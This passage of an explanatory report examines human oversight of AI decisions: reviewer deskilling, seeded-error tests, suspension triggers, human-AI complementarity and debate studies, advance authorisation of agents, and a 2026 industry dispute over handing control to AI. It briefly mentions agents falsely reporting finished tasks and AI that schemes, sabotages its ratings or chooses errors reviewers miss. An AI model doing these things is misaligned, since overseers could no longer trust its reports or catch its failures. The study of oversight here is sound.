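The study did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI, so something else may have changed. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 in three months, and busier doctors may find less. The detection rate with AI was also lower than the earlier unaided rate. Since randomised trials generally find that such software raises detection, patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more hurried. Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill. They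 may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark the screen, a habit that could disappear quickly without it. The study is a good reason to measure unaided performance elsewhere, but its evidence is too weak to predict how much skill a hospital's doctors will lose.

Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, those who had used the AI scored 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. Participants who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who let it write the code.

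In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand school students practising mathematics in Turkey. Students with ordinary access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems, but on a later exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had access. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

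Both experiments tested whether people acquire a skill, so they do not show that experts lose one. They do support Bainbridge's worry that the next generation of operators will not develop the skills to supervise automation. Even if a hospital's senior radiologists still supervise the AI well, in ten years their successors could lack the skill to do so.

### Keeping reviewers able and willing to intervene

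Practice without AI is the obvious remedy for fading skills, and the most relevant evidence comes from aviation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a simulator study of 16 airline pilots. The pilots' hand-flying skills had remained mostly intact, even though they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Practice should therefore cover judgment as well as routine operations. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, some mentioned that they already solve problems without the company's AI to stay sharp.

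This practice need not harm patients. The clinic could have the radiologist read a random 5% of scans without the AI's result, and show it to her only after she has recorded her answer, so that she could still correct a mistake. The clinic could also use her first answers to check whether her skill is fading, but this would take time. If she gets 240 of 300 such scans right over six months, her true rate could be anywhere from 75% to 84%, so the clinic could easily miss a fall as large as the Polish one in one person. It could detect such a fall sooner by pooling the results of several radiologists.

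A short burst of practice with many errors may help reviewers catch errors that are usually rare. In experiments with simulated luggage scans, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) gave people brief sessions in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they were right. Afterwards, they missed fewer targets when targets were rare again. A clinic could begin some shifts with ten known cases, half of them with wrong recommendations. Unlike a seeded-error test, this practice is meant to make the reviewer more alert than usual, so the clinic should not use the results to estimate how she normally performs.

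Rotation is meant to prevent fatigue, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands late in a session. But in a breast screening trial involving nearly 1.2 million women in England, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had the two readers of each batch of scans work through it in different orders, so that they would not be tired on the same scans. This did not increase the number of cancers found, and the readers did not find fewer cancers towards the end of a batch. The batches were short, and the readers were specialists who knew that each scan mattered. A clinic should look at its own log before it reorganises shifts. Rotating people between reviewing with AI and reading without it may be more useful, because it also gives them practice.

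Workload limits should be based on how long a proper check takes. The benefits official with one minute per claim couldn't do a six-minute check, however alert she was.

Reviewers also have to be willing to override the AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure staff by how many cases they process, and that training should include cases the AI is known to get wrong. The evidence for such protection is indirect. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer errors in following automated advice when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance than when they had to answer for other things. This suggests judging reviewers by how well they decide over many cases, including those where they agreed with the AI. If they have to explain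 only their wrong overrides, they will soon learn to approve the AI's recommendations.

### When to suspend the system

An organisation should decide in advance which results will make it stop using the AI, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain them away. These triggers follow from the tests above:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| An override did not take effect | Stop automatic action at once, until the fault is found and fixed |
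| Reviewers catch too few seeded errors | Limit the AI to cases where an error does little harm, and retest |
| Overrides spoil more good decisions than they correct | Stop the overrides that do harm, or retrain the reviewers |
| The AI's error rate exceeds its limit, overall or for one group | Suspend the AI for the cases affected |
| The supplier changes the model, or someone moves the threshold | Keep the old version until the new one has passed |
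| The caseload leaves less time than a proper check takes | Reduce the caseload or stop describing the decisions as reviewed |

The second trigger needs a numerical threshold. Suppose the clinic wants reviewers to catch 80% of seeded errors and acts if they catch 34 or fewer out of 50. Reviewers whose true rate is 80% would fail about 3% of the time by chance. If their true rate had fallen to 60%, they would fail about 90% of the time. But if the clinic ran the test every month, reviewers who still catch 80% would have about a 31% chance of failing at least once in a year. A single failure is therefore a reason to restrict the AI and retest, while a second failure soon afterwards would justify suspending it. Where one missed error could kill someone, the clinic may prefer to suspend the AI after the first failure and accept more false alarms.

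Suspending the AI also depends on having people who can still do the work. If a hospital's radiologists had lost their skills, its fallback plan would not work in practice. An occasional day without the AI, preferably when extra colleagues are available, would test both the staff and the plan.

Before restarting, the organisation should test the repaired system on cases it did not use to find or fix the problem. Chatrath and colleagues likewise tested their review policies for AI agents on separate cases. Under their approach, an agent qualifies for a task only if at least one of the amounts of review under consideration reaches the required reliability. Approval covers only the agent, kind of case and form of review that were tested, so a clinic that changes any of these needs new evidence.

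## Keeping control when the AI is better than the person

The AI in the earlier clinic example gets 120 of 1,000 scans wrong, which leaves a careful reviewer plenty to correct. Suppose a newer AI gets only 10 wrong, and the reviewer corrects five of those errors. If she also rejects more than five of the AI's 990 right answers (about 0.5%), the team does worse than the AI alone.

In general, her review improves accuracy only if:

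*f* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

Here *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors she catches, and *f* is the share of its right answers she wrongly rejects. If she always catches half of the errors, her margin shrinks quickly as the AI improves:

| AI errors per 1,000 | Errors she catches | Right answers she can reject before the team falls behind |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 60 | 60 of 880 (6.8%) |
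| 10 | 5 | 5 of 990 (0.5%) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 of 999 (0.05%) |

The clinic's reviewer wrongly rejected 30 of 880 right answers, or 3.4%, and her team still narrowly beat the old AI. At the same rate, she would reject about 34 of the new AI's right answers. Even if she caught half of its errors, the team would get 961 scans right, compared with 990 for the AI alone.

The odds that the new AI is wrong on a given scan are 1 to 99, so she should override it only if she notices something at least 99 times as common when it is wrong as when it is right. It would also be hard to show that she is this selective. To be 95% sure that she rejects fewer than 0.5% of right answers, the clinic would have to see her judge about 600 of them without rejecting any.

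A person who checks an AI's decisions can introduce more errors than she catches without making the team more harmful than the AI alone, if the errors she catches are worse. For example, if a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and she catches five cancers the AI missed, she can cause up to 50 false alarms before the team does more harm than the AI. A clinic could therefore let her recall patients the AI cleared, but not cancel the AI's recalls.

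### Combining human and AI ratings

Some AI systems already check the output of language models better than the people who do this work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether people can still contribute. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's model Gemini was accurate. A judgment counted as right if it matched the label from high-quality human raters.

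The AI rater splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. It repeats this process 50 times per sentence and takes the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence is the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. The researchers applied a simple deferral rule, using the majority verdict of several people instead when the AI's confidence was 62% or lower.

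| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone (majority vote) | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

The combination beat the AI because the AI's confidence was a rough guide to when it might be wrong, and because the sentences that were hard for the AI were not equally hard for people. The reported gain may be slightly too high, since the researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

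Jain and colleagues also compared nine kinds of AI help with no help. Only one significantly raised people's accuracy on the 280 sentences: search results with selected quotations, but without the AI's reasoning or verdict. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and left it about the same as without help when the verdict was wrong.

The fuller versions led to over-reliance. People who saw the AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning scored about 85% when the AI was right, higher than with any other kind of help, but they did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. People who saw only a verdict and a confidence figure also did worse than unaided people in those cases. The experiment supports giving people evidence instead of a recommendation, and it used a more realistic task than earlier tests.

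In a later round, when the pool of raters had had more practice, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% at first. The evidence no longer helped raters, and the version with reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An organisation therefore has to retest its reviewers' tools when the reviewers improve, as well as when the AI does.

### A broader test with a smaller gain

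Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same approach on 1,886 items from nine sources, testing knowledge, fact-finding, understanding of long texts and the detection of deception. More than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered the items. The researchers left out one source on which the AI was almost perfect, used part of the rest to set the deferral rules, and tested the rules on the remaining 952 items.

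People's majority answers were right 49.9% of the time and the AI's 68.9%. The best combination reached 69.3%, a gain of about four items over the AI alone, which could easily be due to chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so a perfect rule for choosing between them could have reached about 78%. The actual rules achieved only about a twentieth of that possible gain.

The rules failed because the AI was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception tests, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. This is a serious problem because a deceptive AI is one of the things overseers most need to catch. On these tests, people were better than the AI at noticing manipulation and everyday fraud, but worse at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work.

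People usually did no better than the AI, even where it was least confident. On 122 such items, people scored 28.4% and the AI scored 37.7%. But in the DeepMind study, people beat the AI by 11 points on the sentences where its confidence was low.

When people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, they scored 38.3% on these items. They improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

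Xu and colleagues also had the AI break questions into smaller ones and pass those it had low confidence on to people. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. It did not help people detect deception. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI produced subtasks about gardening and none about whether the other AI was behaving suspiciously.

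The participants were not experts, and specialists might have added more on the science questions. But the best models of late 2026 are much stronger than GPT-5-mini and would leave people fewer errors to correct.

### Debate and critique

In a debate, two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each side is meant to expose the other's errors, so that the person can judge a question she could not have answered herself. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this in experiments with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know about, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic.

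Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Participants who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, did not improve. Weighting votes by confidence worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting participants discuss the case after the debate brought no further gain.

These gains are real but start from low accuracy. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Weaker AI models did not gain consistently from the debates, but most of those that started without an implanted belief did far better than the people. GPT-5.2, for instance, was right 84.9% of the time before the debate and 90.4% after. Debate can therefore make people better judges but still leave them much less accurate than an AI judge.

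*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, also found debate better than a single adviser. The accuracy of people who held mainstream scientific views fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the single adviser disagreed with them.

Real advisers are usually right, and people know it, so they are harder to beat than a single adviser that is wrong half the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that their AI was right most of the time but not always. Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both answers, which helped when the AI was wrong but brought no overall gain. In a second study, people who researched the AI's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

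Recchia and colleagues also re-analysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment, in which people using a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, longer conversations with the model were associated with worse answers. People may have succeeded by answering the questions they already knew and copying the model's answers to the rest. That strategy will help less as models become able to answer nearly every question their users can. Recchia and colleagues therefore want evidence that any method of oversight works better than simply accepting the AI's answer.

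The DeepMind study included a short form of debate, which neither helped nor harmed. Past results, as Carro and colleagues summarise them, suggest why debate has a mixed record. It has helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but without that advantage it has not consistently beaten letting the judge answer directly.

AI critics, which point out flaws in work, have a similar limit. According to Jain and colleagues, OpenAI's CriticGPT outperformed individual people in 2024, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. A shared critique may also make reviewers less independent. In a tiny test reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers who saw the same AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

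### The options and what they cost

An organisation with a very accurate AI can keep people in control in several ways. The figures below assume an AI that is right on 990 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers who catch half of its errors and reject 3.4% of its right answers.

| Option | What people decide | Correct decisions per 1,000 | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto on every case | Each case | 961 | 29 more wrong decisions than the AI alone |
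| Veto if two reviewers agree | Cases that both would reject | About 991 | A second person's time, and fewer errors caught |
| Goals, standards and audits | The rules, and whether to use the AI | 990 at first | Nobody considers most individual cases |
| Authorisation in advance | Which kinds of action the AI may take | 990, apart from cases it passes on | Some harm shows only afterwards |
| Handover with a right of appeal | Contested cases | About 991 | Errors that nobody contests remain |

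The two-reviewer veto does better because two people rarely make the same mistaken override. If the second person judges independently and is equally good, the pair reverses 2.5 of the AI's errors and about 1.2 of its right answers. But if the same odd features mislead both, the result moves back towards 961.

Having people set goals and standards and audit the AI's decisions keeps the AI's accuracy and lets people change how it decides future cases. Jain and colleagues expect oversight of AI training to move in this direction, with people writing the rules and checking the AI raters. But the better the AI, the fewer errors a random audit finds. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a random audit of 100 cases would find one error on average, and 37% of such audits would find none. Auditors should therefore also look at complaints and at groups the AI may serve badly.

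Auditing is also a different job from deciding. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, most people asked to oversee an AI that graded students' tests began by regrading all the tests themselves. Without training for the new role, an organisation's audits may become a slower version of case-by-case review.

Human review is more useful when people can appeal, because the reviewer sees a higher share of errors. Suppose the AI decides benefits claims and its ten errors are all wrong refusals. If five of those claimants appeal, along with 50 whose decisions were right, the AI is wrong in one in 11 appeals, compared with one in 100 claims overall. A reviewer with the rates above would correct 2.5 errors and introduce 1.7. She would make the team slightly more accurate if she heard only the appeals, but less accurate if she checked every claim. The five wrongly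 refused people who did not appeal would still be refused.

### Authorising an agent's actions in advance

An AI agent takes so many small steps that a person who approved each one would lose most of the benefit of having it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose that the person who delegates the work decide beforehand what the agent may do. They call the result a "normative agenda", and it has four kinds of content:

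- the purposes of the work, and which of them come first if they conflict
- the actions, data and contacts that the agent may and may not use
- the values and commitments it should weigh when no rule settles the matter
- the conditions under which it must stop and ask a person.

In their main example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full calendar. But over a week, most of the people it turns away are students who wanted supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head would never have accepted this pattern, but no single refusal would have alerted her to it.

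She should therefore inspect the agent's record for patterns, revise the agenda and repeat the cycle. Here she would find that she had never written down how much supervising students matters to her. Baum and colleagues see this as a way to meet the tracking condition of meaningful human control, because the agent's behaviour responds to her lasting commitments as well as her immediate instructions.

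She also remains answerable for what the agent does. If it harms someone, others may demand that she explain and justify the agenda, even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. Being answerable does not automatically make her blameworthy. The company that built the agent and the institution that deployed it keep their own duties. Otherwise, she could be blamed for faults she could not have prevented.

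Advance authorisation allows more control than a veto that nobody has time to use, but it has drawbacks. The students had missed a week of supervision before the pattern appeared. The method also depends on honest records, and Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. They warn against writing agendas and keeping logs as a mere formality, and conclude that an organisation that cannot meet the conditions should postpone using an agent. Their account is philosophical, and they do not test whether people can write and revise such agendas well.

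### Is control worth the extra errors?

One reason to accept lower accuracy is accountability. A claimant who loses her income should be able to demand reasons from someone who had the power to decide otherwise. This justifies making a person accountable, but not necessarily having that person approve each case. Under anticipatory oversight the person is accountable for the rules, and in an appeal the reviewer is accountable for her own decision.

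Legitimacy is a stronger reason to keep people in control when the state makes the decision. People may reasonably want to be governed by those they can vote out, even if a machine would govern more efficiently. The argument is weaker for reading a mammogram, since most patients presumably care more about a correct result than about who produced it. A clinic could let each patient choose between a human and an AI reader, which would give control to the person who bears the risk.

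An AI's accuracy on past cases is also weak evidence of what it is trying to do. Jain and colleagues warn that future systems may scheme and sabotage the ratings meant to check them, which they give as a reason to keep people involved. Human review can therefore be worthwhile even if it adds errors in a normal year. Suppose it causes five extra errors per 1,000 cases in a normal year, but would prevent 100 if the AI began to fail in some new way. Review then reduces the expected number of errors if the chance of such a failure is above about 5% a year. This assumes that reviewers would notice the failure, but an AI trying to mislead them would choose errors they tend to miss.

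The insurance argument also applies to honest mistakes that one AI repeats in many places. If 500 doctors each misjudge 1% of their patients, they will often misjudge different kinds of patient, and a second doctor may correct the first. If all 500 follow the same AI, the second doctor will repeat the first one's error. This is a good reason to keep some independent judgment and to look for patterns across cases, but a weaker reason for a veto on every case, because a doctor who sees one patient at a time may not recognise the pattern.

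The main argument against the veto is that the reviewer controls the decision but her extra errors harm other people. In a screening programme for 100,000 women, a reviewer with the rates above would cause 2,900 more wrong decisions than the AI alone. Those who want the veto should therefore have to justify it, at least where people agree on what a correct decision is and can measure it.

Human review can also give false assurance, as Ben Green argues about government algorithms. When the AI is very accurate, how often reviewers agree with it doesn't show whether they are checking its decisions. If the organisation can't show that its reviewers notice errors planted to test them, the review may be making decisions less accurate without giving people real control.

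### The dispute among AI leaders in November 2026

The leaders of AI companies disagreed over a much larger version of the same question in late 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on 25 November, that many people at the AI company Anthropic want humanity to hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Unnamed sources described a consensus among some employees that people will, and in many cases should, hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it.

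Mills describes the argument that refusing to give up control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone. Supporters compare this to driving, arguing that people should drive much less if autonomous cars prove safer.

Executives at rival companies had been arguing the opposite, that society should not hand control to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

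In his essay *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, opposes the view that AI will sideline humans. The Harvard Crimson (2026) reports, in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, on the lecture behind the essay. In it, he said that people in the industry share this view because they think the outcome "is inevitable", not because they think it is good. For example, an AI developer quoted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI but could see no other outcome once superintelligence arrives.

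Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that he also ruled out giving up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Amodei distinguished AI completing a task from AI governing society, which he called "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

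His view on the second was "mixed". His examples were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), quotes him saying that more freedom for AI in such work is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives". He would still consider limits where AI builds the next AI too independently, or where people need time to adapt to losing their jobs.

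Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with his criticism of the slogans. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. In February he had spoken of wanting to hand "life-critical" and safety-critical cases over to AI, but he had also said that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

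These remarks are consistent if "life-critical" refers to tasks such as driving or diagnosis. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) still thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds Amodei's reply consistent with his public record and considers the Axios framing uncharitable, since people already leave some decisions to AI. But Mowshowitz also thinks no AI company has a good plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence.

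Amodei's distinction between doing a task and governing is clear for a mammogram or a legislature, but a benefits ruling falls in between. An AI that applies a fixed deadline is completing a task, but one that decides in a million cases who is too ill to work is also making policy, even if no law gives it that power. Giving AI many such tasks could amount to handing it control without anyone having chosen to. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's similar fear that people will no longer understand the systems that control their world.

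In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits could keep human judgment useful for longer, but people would forgo whatever a more capable AI would have done better. The limits would not help the clinic's reviewer, because her AI already outperforms her.
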